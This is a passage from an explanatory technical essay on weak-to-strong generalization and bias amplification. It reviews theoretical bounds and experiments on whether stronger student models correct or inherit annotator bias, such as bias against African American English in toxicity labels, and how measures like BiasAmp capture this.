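If the student in the example corrects exactly 228 posts, it disagrees with the annotators on 263, so the theorem puts its error rate at no more than 0.263 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.2), or 20.3%. This bound is looser than the direct calculation but still well below 30%. The theorem adds a penalty for posts where the student isn't robust, and another version covers students that give most neighbours the same label.

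The researchers tested the theorem on film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours. The student's error rates below are the worst of five training runs, and the limits come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

| True label of the review | Estimated c | Rule's error rate | Theorem's limit | Student's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

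The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did no better than the rule on positive ones, so the difference in error rates between the two classes grew from 22 to 31 percentage points. This shows that a student can correct some of its supervisor's errors and keep others. Two classes are too few to show that expansion explains this pattern, especially as the rule was also much less accurate on positive reviews.

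### A bias that covers a whole dialect

A bias against African American English (AAE) can leave a mislabelled post with no correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless posts are in AAE, and a post's neighbours are always in the same dialect. If annotators mislabel 90 of the AAE posts and 90 of the other 900, a student could mark all 100 AAE posts as toxic and label the rest correctly.

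This student is right on 810 of the 820 correctly labelled posts, but none of the 810 has an AAE neighbour. They can therefore neighbour at most 90 of the 180 mislabelled posts, so c is at most about 0.5. The student's errors fall from 180 to 100, but the false positive rate gap rises from 80 points to 100. Treating the AAE posts as a separate class doesn't help, because the theorem would then require annotators to mislabel fewer than half of them.

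The student is less likely to pass on the errors if they are fewer and scattered at random. It is also less likely to pass them on if they depend on one reclaimed word, because the same post without that word is probably labelled correctly. The student can learn from the correctly labelled version if it treats the two as similar.

For a whole dialect, the corresponding neighbour is a translation into standard English. A student that gave an AAE post and its translation the same label could use the correct label on one to fix the wrong label on the other. Most language models probably don't fully meet this condition, since they show bias against AAE as annotators.

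### Splitting the supervisor's error

Other theoretical models deal with numerical scores, such as a toxicity rating, instead of yes-or-no labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) analyzes a student that has fixed pretrained features and trains only a final layer. Training picks the function, among those the student can express, with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's scores. The remaining difference is called the misfit.

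Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can express the true scores, and that any blend of two functions it can express is also one it can express. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof is geometric. The supervisor is a point outside the set of functions the student can express, and the truth is a point inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the student's error is therefore at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

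The misfit measures the error that the student leaves behind, so a bias that the student copies perfectly adds nothing to it. Li and Cai separate the two parts explicitly. They consider a student that can express any weighted sum of its features, in which case training is an exact projection. The supervisor's error e then splits into two perpendicular parts. The student can represent the transmitted part, Pe, and cannot represent the filtered part, Qe. If "risk" means average squared error, then

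supervisor's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖².

Here A is the risk the student would have after training on true labels. The student inherits the transmitted error in full and drops the filtered error. It beats its supervisor only if the filtered error, ‖Qe‖², is larger than A.

Supervisors with an average risk of 5 can therefore produce students with an average risk of either 3 or 6. In Li and Cai's example, A is 2 and the two supervisors have risks of 8 and 2. If the student can represent only the smaller supervisor error, training on each supervisor separately gives student risks of 2 + 0 and 2 + 2, an average of 3. If the student can represent only the larger error, the risks are 2 + 8 and 2 + 0, an average of 6.

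Li and Cai prove that even knowing the size of every supervisor's error, and how the errors overlap, generally isn't enough to determine the student's risk. It could lie anywhere between A and A plus the risk of the supervisors' combined labels.

### Why greater capacity is not enough

The formula has a troubling implication for stronger students, as an example shows. Suppose half of all posts are in AAE, and a post's true toxicity score is unrelated to its dialect. The supervisor scores AAE posts 0.2 too high and other posts 0.2 too low, creating a gap of 0.4 between the groups. It also makes errors of 0.4 in either direction, in an obscure pattern unrelated to toxicity or dialect. Its risk is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. The table compares three students with increasingly rich features.

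| What the student can represent | Risk on true labels (A) | Transmitted error | Student's risk | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of what makes posts toxic | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All of it, plus dialect | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| All of it, plus dialect and the obscure pattern | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The second student removes 80% of the supervisor's error but learns all of the bias. The third has the richest features and reproduces the supervisor exactly. Adding features can lower A but never the transmitted error, so in this model greater capacity alone does not make a student correct its supervisor. A bias against AAE is probably part of the transmitted error, because the dialect is visible in the words and language models already respond to it.

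Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Their larger students also had more pretraining, and the researchers usually retrained the whole model. Li and Cai's formula assumes squared loss, fixed features and a linear learner. Under these assumptions, training on a blend of two sets of labels produces the same blend of the students trained on each set. Training all of a language model's parameters breaks these assumptions, and all of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data.

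The misfit result extends to classification, with some changes to the training. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Their student blends the outputs of many final layers and minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two sets, and the proof requires the reverse of the usual order. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ordinary classifier training.

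*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumptions about what the student can express. It shows that a student will beat its supervisor if it comes close enough to an average over possible supervisors, and that large students come close enough in one regression example. Greater capacity helps here, but averaging only removes errors that differ between supervisors, so a bias against AAE that they all share would remain.

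### Regularization and limited data

A student may be able to represent a bias and still not learn all of it. Regularization, for example, penalises large weights and so limits how closely a student fits its labels. With a common form called ridge regression, the student keeps a share

ψ / (ψ + λ)

of each pattern in the labels, where ψ is the pattern's strength in the student's features and λ is the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, the student keeps 90% of a pattern with strength 9 but only 9% of a pattern with strength 0.1. Regularization therefore reduces a dialect bias without losing much of the true signal only if dialect is a much weaker feature than toxicity.

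Because regularization also shrinks the true signal, wrong labels can occasionally be better for the student than correct ones. Li and Cai give the example of a student that predicts exactly half the value of any label it was trained on. If the true value is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student correctly predicts 1. It would have predicted 0.5 if it had been trained on the true label.

Early stopping has a similar effect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies an extremely wide student network with fixed random features and a narrower supervisor of the same kind. After training for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern. If training runs to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor. If it stops at the right time, the student's error can fall to roughly the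 square of the supervisor's, on a scale where predicting zero for everything has an error of 1. For a supervisor with an error of 0.1, the student's error can never fall below 0.01.

These gains are possible because the supervisor's errors lie mostly in patterns that the student learns late. But a student may learn a bias tied to dialect early, as happened with the real labelling errors in *NOISEBENCH*. Oliveira and Paquette also found that when the truth combines simple and complex patterns, different parts can need different stopping times.

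Limited data can keep a student from learning some of its supervisor's errors, even without a penalty or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student with the same features and training method as its supervisor. With m labels, the student can learn patterns in at most m independent directions, so it cannot copy the supervisor completely. It misses the true signal if m is too small and can pick up the supervisor's noise if m is too large. Depending on the noise and the features, the student may outperform its supervisor over one range of m, over two separate ranges, or whenever m is smaller than the number of features.

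The researchers then gave the student more features than its supervisor. In that case, the supervisor's errors are filtered by whichever is scarcer, labels or features. If labels are scarcer, adding too many eventually removes the student's advantage, but if features are scarcer, more labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which additional labels eventually eliminated the gains of language-model students too. But the supervisor's errors in the theory come from random noise in its own training data, so the theory doesn't show that a small dataset would filter out a consistent bias.

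The same caution applies to one of the mechanisms in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025). If the supervisor's regularization penalty was too small, the supervisor has fitted some of the random noise in its training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, a student trained with ordinary ridge regression can never beat the supervisor. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) likewise finds that a regularized student's error can shrink faster than its supervisor's as the models and datasets grow, which doesn't happen in linear regression without regularization.

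### Features that favour the right answer

Pretraining is more promising, because it can make the truth easier to fit than the bias. Moniri and Hassani model this with a student whose features emphasise one direction. The emphasis lowers the student's error by ζ² times a non-negative quantity, where ζ is the direction's correlation with the truth. In simulations, students with a high ζ could beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, but students with a low ζ could not. For toxicity, pretraining would have to emphasise what makes a post hostile more than it emphasises dialect, because a student whose features emphasise dialect would learn the bias more easily.

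Moniri and Hassani also study a neural network whose features change during training. The supervisor learns only the easy part of the task, while the student already knows the hard part from pretraining. After one training step on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned the easy part and still knows the hard part, although too much training could make it forget the hard part. A student might similarly learn a platform's definition of toxicity from annotators while keeping an understanding of AAE from pretraining. But the supervisor in this model only lacks knowledge, whereas biased annotators also teach something false.

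A student can even use its supervisor's labels to learn a signal that the supervisor can't use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies data in which some examples contain an easy signal, some a hard signal and some both. The supervisor can use only the easy signal, so its labels are random on examples that contain only the hard one. It labels examples with both signals correctly, and the student can learn from these how the hard signal relates to the correct label.

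In one simulation, 40% of examples had only the easy signal, 30% only the hard one and 30% both. The supervisor was right 85.1% of the time. A student with 75 labels did about as well as the supervisor, and one with 2,000 labels did better. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. Oh and colleagues prove that with this much data, a student that stops training early enough gives the true answer even for the training examples that the supervisor mislabelled.

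In the AAE case, the easy signal might be an obviously friendly phrase that leads annotators to label a post correctly despite its dialect. A student could learn from these posts how people write friendly messages in AAE and apply this to posts without the phrase. But the simulation depends on the supervisor's errors coming from random guessing. Of every 1,000 examples, 600 contain the hard signal, and the supervisor labels about 450 of them correctly and 150 incorrectly. If it instead mislabeled every example that had only the hard signal, as annotators with a consistent bias might, it would label 300 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and the hard signal would no longer predict the label.

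## Can accuracy improve while bias against a group stays the same?

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 other posts. Half of the posts in each group are toxic and the rest are harmless. The supervisor marks 150 harmless AAE posts and 50 harmless posts in the other group as toxic, and it misses 100 toxic posts in each group. Its student marks the same harmless posts as toxic but misses only 25 toxic posts in each group.

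| | Supervisor | Student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on AAE posts | 75% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on other posts | 85% | 92.5% |
| False positive rate, AAE posts | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate, other posts | 10% | 10% |

The student is more accurate on both groups, but the groups' false positive rates still differ by 20 points. Even separate accuracy figures for each group would not show this difference. Overall accuracy shows even less when the group is small. If harmless AAE posts make up 5% of all posts, cutting their false positive rate from 30% to 10% raises overall accuracy by only one point.

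In a theoretical analysis by Yao and colleagues, the supervisor's systematic errors limit how good even a well-pretrained student can become, which gives some reason to expect cases like this.

### Fairness in income predictions

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stronger student is also fairer than its supervisor. The experiments used Pythia language models and the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. In the main experiment, a 14-million-parameter model learned from true incomes and then labelled new records, and a 410-million-parameter model trained on those labels.

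The researchers measured unfairness by the demographic parity difference (DPD), the gap between the shares of men and women for whom a model predicts a high income. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 20% of women, the DPD is 5 percentage points.

To reduce this gap, they added a fairness penalty to the training loss. For each person, the penalty is

λ(a − ā)f(x),

where a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, ā is the average of a in the data, f(x) is the model's prediction and λ sets the strength. Suppose 60% of the people are men, and a is 1 for men. The penalty then adds 0.4 times the prediction for each man and subtracts 0.6 times the prediction for each woman. Averaged over everyone, this equals 0.24 times the difference between the average predictions for men and women, so a model can lower its loss by narrowing the gap. The formula continues to reward the model after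 the gap has reversed, so λ must not be too large.

| Models trained with the penalty | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | Student about as unfair as its supervisor |
| Supervisor only | Both fairer than before, but student no fairer than its supervisor |
| Both | Student significantly fairer than its supervisor |

Without the penalty, the student inherited its supervisor's disparity despite being 29 times as large. When the penalty was applied only to the supervisor, the student inherited a smaller disparity. The student improved on its supervisor only when its own training also included the penalty, and adding the confidence loss helped further. The largest reduction in unfairness was 3 percentage points, or 60%, which implies the DPD fell from about 5 points to 2. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

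Penalising both models also helped when the supervisor had 70 million parameters and when the student had 1 billion or 6.9 billion. Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) report the same overall result in the published version of the study.

Unlike the fairness results, the robustness results showed students doing better than their supervisors without any special training, both on sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, and on text altered to fool them. A larger pretrained model is probably better at recognising the same meaning in different words. But pretraining does little to discourage it from using a link between sex and income that helps it predict the labels.

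DPD ignores people's true incomes, so a lower DPD can come from new errors as well as from less bias. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a dataset earn more than $50,000. A perfect classifier would have a DPD of 20 points. A classifier that predicted a high income for 20% of each group would have a DPD of zero, but for every 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would miss at least 100 high-earning men and wrongly predict a high income for at least 100 women.

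Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared true positive rates (the share of actual high earners in each group that a model identifies) and found the same trend. This comparison uses true incomes but leaves out false positives, which are the main concern for people who write in AAE.

The models were also very small. The strong student in the main experiment here had fewer parameters than the weak supervisor in EleutherAI's experiments, which had 500 million. Making the supervisor fairer may not always help the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studies distillation, in which a model learns from another model that is usually larger. It finds that if training removes only part of the supervisor's bias, the student may amplify what remains.

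### When the supervisor and student see different mixes

Liu and colleagues studied how a student's advantage depends on the share of minority examples in the data. Minority examples are those that break the usual pattern, such as a camel in a pasture. Let p be their share in the supervisor's training data, and q their share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student.

In the theory, the supervisor learns from a limited number of labels with random noise, so its predictions are slightly off. It is most reliable on data with the same mix as its training data, just as a line fitted to scattered points is most reliable near the middle of those points. If the student represents the groups so differently that it cannot copy how the supervisor's errors vary between them, it instead learns the supervisor's average error over the data it receives. This error is smallest when q equals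 p and grows with the squared difference between them.

If the student has unlimited labels from its supervisor, the two models' errors are proportional to

supervisor: d + s(t − p)²

student: 1 + s(q − p)².

t is the minority share in the test data, d is one more than the number of features the supervisor uses to represent the group, and s measures how far apart the groups are in those features. If d is 3, s is 50, p is 0.4 and t is 0.5, the supervisor's error is 3.5.

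| Minority share in the student's data (q) | Student's error | Student's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | −2.0 |

Training the supervisor on additional correct labels would help the student in the last row, because the supervisor's errors come from having too few. With more labels from the same supervisor, the student would only learn the supervisor's average error more precisely.

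The student's formula does not contain t, so the student is equally wrong on both groups. It can therefore be fairer but less accurate than its supervisor, the reverse of the example at the start of this section. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write medical image reports, similarly warns that a model can look fair because it is equally poor for every group.

The exact formula is doubtful, though. The error on a test that is half minority should be the average of the errors on the two groups, but if p is 0.5, the formula gives the supervisor an error of d on that test and d + 0.25s on each group, which is impossible. The derivation appears to leave out the variation between groups within each dataset. Including it would shrink the squared terms, so the formula probably overstates how easily the student's advantage disappears.

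Experiments on images provide better evidence that a mismatch matters. Liu and colleagues trained the final layers of ten pairs of pretrained image models on four datasets:

- Waterbirds, in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land
- BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender usually go together
- BG-COCO, in which cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors
- ImageNet-9, which has nine kinds of object on typical backgrounds

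They then raised the minority share in the student's data and measured the student's gain, which is its accuracy minus its supervisor's. A "skewed" supervisor had trained on the dataset's usual mix of groups, and a "balanced" one had trained on equal shares of each group.

| Dataset | Usual minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose | Skewed supervisor: pairs whose gain fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
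| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Accuracy on the worst-served group followed a similar pattern in the three datasets that have clear groups.

The last column is surprising: more balanced data usually reduced the student's advantage. A likely reason is that a skewed supervisor mislabels many minority images. Suppose the supervisor is right on 95% of majority images and 60% of minority images. If 5% of the student's images are from the minority, about 7% of the labels are wrong. If half are from the minority, 22.5% are wrong, and most of those errors follow the background.

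### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues designed their method of retraining a student on its most confident examples for these mismatched cases. The retraining uses the loss

(1 − Pʳ) / r.

P is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and r is a number between 0 and 1. When r is close to 0, the loss is almost the same as the ordinary loss, −ln(P). When r is 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of only 5% has a loss of 1.25 instead of 3.00, and influences the student only 12% as much as in ordinary training. The method can be used without knowing which group an example belongs to. The researchers tried several values of r and cut-offs for confidence, and a trainer would need some trusted labels to choose between them.

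The table gives the average improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The figures are relative, so a 32% improvement could mean a rise in accuracy from 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, skewed student data: overall | Worst group | Skewed supervisor, balanced student data: overall | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
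| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

The worst group's accuracy rose most on Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor, even though the confident examples used for retraining came almost entirely from the majority. Discarding minority images can help the minority if many of their labels are wrong. Retraining on all the images instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points. Using the ordinary loss lowered it by 2.4 points, so the choice of examples mattered more than the loss.

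But overall accuracy can improve more than accuracy on the worst group. With a skewed supervisor on BG-COCO, overall accuracy rose by 4.5% and worst-group accuracy by 3.7%. The worst group started from a lower accuracy, so it gained fewer percentage points and the gap between the two probably widened. The same applies to BFFHQ with a balanced supervisor.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide when the supervisor's errors are consistent. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its supervisor's blind spots. If the labels are consistently biased against AAE, this method could therefore keep the wrong labels, as a loss-based filter would.

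### Evidence from hate speech labels

Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues used toxicity labels. The income supervisor learned from true incomes, and the image experiments concern imbalanced data more than wrong labels. So neither study tests what happens when people teach a model a false rule about a group.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, which uses German TikTok comments about immigration. They trained four small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants, using either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. They scored the classifiers from 0 to 100 against the majority judgements of human annotators, giving hostile and other comments equal weight. Three of the four scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher with GPT-5.2's labels.

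GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5, another language model, did so 55 points more often. These differences had a negligible effect on the classifiers' overall scores. They also did not show in the overall balance of errors, since classifiers trained on either GPT-5.2's or human labels made just over two false positives for every missed hostile comment.

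The classifiers trained on language models' labels were also more confident in their mistakes. Classifiers trained on human labels were over 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. This is another reason not to treat confidence as evidence that a label is right.

The study shows that better overall scores can coexist with a large systematic bias in the training labels. It does not show whether a stronger student would amplify or correct that bias, because the classifiers were much smaller than the models that labelled their data. The bias also concerned a topic rather than a dialect, and the six human annotators, who were mostly white, may have had biases of their own.

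*EduFair-Bench* (2026) also suggests that ability and fairness need separate tests. It compared five language models as tutors for simulated pupils described as having different backgrounds. The smallest model treated the pupils most consistently, while the four more capable ones all showed wide gaps. Reinforcement learning aimed at better teaching shifted the bias between groups without removing it. However, the models were not trained on a common supervisor's labels, so their differences could have many causes.

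*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* applies weak-to-strong training to toxicity, but no published experiment appears to have trained weaker and stronger students on the same biased toxicity labels and compared their false positive rate gaps. That experiment would need many harmless AAE posts with trusted labels. With only 25 such posts, a measured false positive rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 9 points. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* likewise concludes that the usual check against a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal dialect bias.

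## When does a model amplify the bias in its labels?

Amplification is most likely when a student can recognise a group more easily than it can work out the right answer. Suppose annotators mark 60% of posts in African American English (AAE) and 20% of other posts as toxic. A simple student recognises the dialect but understands little of the content, so the best it can do is give every AAE post a 60% probability of a toxic label and every other post a 20% probability. If it marks posts as toxic when that probability is above 50%, it marks all the AAE posts and none of the others, and a gap of 40 percentage points in the labels becomes a gap of 100 in the predictions. This is an extreme case of the threshold effect described earlier, because the student can't tell any two posts in a group apart.

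Ordinary training favours this outcome, because it brings the student closer to the annotators' labels than copying their rates would.

| | AAE posts marked toxic | Other posts marked toxic | Agreement with the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student that picks the likelier label | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Student that marks posts at random, at the annotators' rates | 60% | 20% | 60% |

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training labels contain two nurses for every doctor and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them, the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. A model that chose labels at random in the same proportions would keep the two-to-one ratio. Such a model would be hard to use for content moderation, though, because it would treat identical posts differently.

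### Measuring amplification with BiasAmp

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed the measure BiasAmp. For each group, it takes the share of posts that the student marks as toxic and subtracts the share with toxic labels. The difference counts as positive if it goes in the direction in which the labels already lean, and as negative if it goes the other way. BiasAmp is the average over the groups. In the example, the student's rate is 40 points higher than the labels' for AAE posts and 20 points lower for the others, so

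BiasAmp = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3.

With two groups, the score is half the growth in the gap. A score of zero means the student inherits the gap, and a negative score means the student narrows it.

A student that uses some of the content amplifies the bias less. Suppose it can sort each group's posts into a harsher-sounding half and a milder half. Annotators marked 90% of the harsher AAE posts and 30% of the milder ones as toxic. For other writers, they marked 35% of the harsher posts and 5% of the milder ones. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%, but the student now marks half of the AAE posts and none of the others. The gap grows from 40 points to 50, and BiasAmp is only 0.05.

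The measure is "directional" because it separates a group's effect on the answer from the answer's effect on a prediction of the group. An older measure had shown that an image model strengthened the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. For toxicity labels, only the effect of dialect on the toxicity prediction matters.

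Some measured amplification comes from the cut-off alone. The same image model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the people, although only 71.2% were men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two shares matched, the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. This would help much less in the AAE example. The annotators marked 40% of all posts as toxic, so a student that matched their total would mark 800 posts. Since AAE posts have the highest scores, all 800 would be in AAE, and BiasAmp would still be 0.2.

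BiasAmp also fails to detect bias that the student introduces itself. *DPA* (2024) shows that the score stays at zero when the labels have no gap between groups, however biased the predictions are. Suppose annotators mark 40% of posts in each group as toxic, and the student marks 60% in one group and 20% in the other. Because the labels favor neither group, the rise in one group cancels the fall in the other when the score is calculated.

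Fairness measures, including BiasAmp, can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy barely changes. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network five times each and found that the ranges of their BiasAmp scores overlapped, so they could not tell which was fairest. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars. Because scores can vary this much between runs, comparing one small model with one large one is not enough to show how size affects bias.

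### Networks that reproduce the labels' rates

Large networks can reproduce a bias at about its original rate instead of amplifying it. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to tell animals from objects after relabelling a random 30% of the cats as objects. An ideal classifier would call every cat an animal, since most cats still had the right label. But a network trained until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, called about 30% of new cats objects, even though the labels did not identify which animals were cats. Its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected.

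They then varied the mislabelled share of one class from 0% to 100%. An ideal student's error rate would jump from 0% to 100% once the share passed one half, but the network's error rate rose roughly in step with the share. Memorising the labels therefore stops a student from correcting wrong labels when they are a minority and from extending them to the whole class when they are a majority.

Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this happens for any group the network could learn to recognise from the same number of examples. It did not happen with a simpler network that couldn't distinguish cats from dogs, or with one whose training stopped before it had fitted all the labels. A language model trained for only one or two passes over its data may not fit all its labels either, so it might behave more like an ideal student.

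How closely a student keeps to its labels' rates matters even more when its predictions become labels for the next student. Taori and Hashimoto study a dataset that gains m human labels and k model labels in every round. If training never moves the bias by more than δ from its level in the current data, the total amplification can never exceed

δ(m + k) / m.

With 1,000 new human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, shifts of up to 2 points per round can add up to at most 10 points. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit. In the paper's experiments, repeated retraining greatly amplified gender bias in a model that labels what people in photographs are doing. Language models that sampled their words at random were considerably more stable than ones that searched for the most probable text.

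### A controlled study of size and training time

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of model size in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided the classes in standard sets of small pictures into "positive" and "negative". They then created two groups by inverting some pictures, like photographic negatives, and leaving the others unchanged. Networks recognised inversion with 100% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 96% on CIFAR-100, a more varied set.

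The researchers created a bias by inverting a share ½ − ε of the positive pictures and ½ + ε of the negative ones. When ε is 0.3, only 20% of inverted pictures are positive, compared with 80% of the others. Every label is correct, but whether a picture is inverted predicts its label. They repeated most experiments 20 times with different divisions of the classes and measured BiasAmp on new pictures with the same bias.

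Networks consistently amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε. On the clothing pictures, amplification grew with the bias until the bias was nearly complete. Amplification then fell to zero, because a gap that is already 100 points cannot grow. Amplification was also zero when ε was zero, but BiasAmp is almost bound to be zero when the labels are balanced.

To study capacity, Hall and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 8 to 110 layers, with 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In all three cases, bias amplification followed a V shape. It was strong in the smallest or most heavily penalised networks, weakest in those in between, and stronger again in the largest or least penalised ones.

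The researchers suggest different causes for amplification in small and large networks. A small network can't extract the features that identify the objects, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to detect. A large network can identify the objects, but it also has enough capacity to use inversion, which makes it more confident and lowers its training loss. Very large networks tend to be overconfident, which fits the explanation for large networks, but the link between overconfidence and amplification was weak, and no experiment tested either cause directly.

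Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified bias least. Accuracy peaked at a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so choosing weight decay by accuracy alone would leave some avoidable bias.

Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks memorised individual pictures instead of learning the link with inversion.

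Amplification was strongest early in training. With ε at 0.3, a network that uses only inversion is right 80% of the time, and learning to do this is the quickest way to lower the loss. The networks soon classified the typical pictures correctly and got most of the exceptions wrong. As they learned to recognise the objects, accuracy on the exceptions rose and amplification fell, although it crept up again near the end. Early stopping limits the damage from random errors, but it could leave a student at the stage when it relies most on the group.

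Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles: the networks had to detect inversion, and the kind of object defined the group. Early in training, the networks showed less bias than their labels, because the answer was easier to detect than the group. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one that determined the answer and one that determined the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly stronger than the answer picture.

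By this reasoning, a toxicity classifier is at risk of amplifying label bias if it recognises AAE more easily than hostility. That seems likely for a simple classifier, because a single spelling can reveal the dialect, while telling an insult from a joke usually requires reading the whole post.

### Why larger models sometimes look less biased

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, reach a more favourable conclusion about large models in some conditions. They define amplification differently, by comparing one model trained on both groups with two models that each train on a single group:

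amplification = (error gap of the shared model) / (error gap between the separate models).

If the separate models have errors of 10 and 14 and the shared model has errors of 9 and 15, the gap grows from 4 to 6. The ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

Their theory covers linear regression on randomly combined features, where the number of combinations stands for model size. If the data have fewer features than examples, the shared model's error gap shrinks as the model grows and then levels off. If the data have more features than examples, the gap peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, and very large models still amplify bias. Large models amplify bias most when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal.

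The theory also predicts that regularization can have a best level. A very strong penalty gives a ratio near 1. As the penalty weakens, large models amplify the gap more and small ones amplify it less. Models with about as many parameters as examples first reduce the gap and then amplify it, so an intermediate penalty works best for them. Since weakening the penalty resembles training for longer, there can also be a best time to stop training.

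Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. As they enlarged one layer of a network, the difference in error between the colours appeared to shrink and then level off, as predicted. But they had assigned the colours at random and flipped 5% of the labels in each colour, so the networks had no correlation between colour and label to amplify. The difference may have shrunk simply because larger networks learned both colours better.

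In another test, they flipped 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% on green ones. The shared network had similar errors on both colours, while the errors of separate networks differed much more between colours. A shared student can evidently use one group's cleaner labels to learn how to treat the other group. That could help with AAE if annotators were only careless about it, but the flipped labels were wrong in both directions, unlike labels from annotators who tend to call harmless posts toxic.

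The two definitions of amplification can also give different results for the same student. Suppose each group has 1,000 posts, 60% of the AAE posts and 20% of the others are toxic, and all the labels are correct. A student's only mistakes are marking 100 harmless AAE posts as toxic and missing 100 toxic posts by other writers. Its error rate is 10% in both groups, so its error gap is zero. But it marks 70% of AAE posts and 10% of the others as toxic, so the gap between the groups grows from 40 points in the labels to 60 in its predictions, and BiasAmp is 0.1.

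### When a stronger shortcut helps

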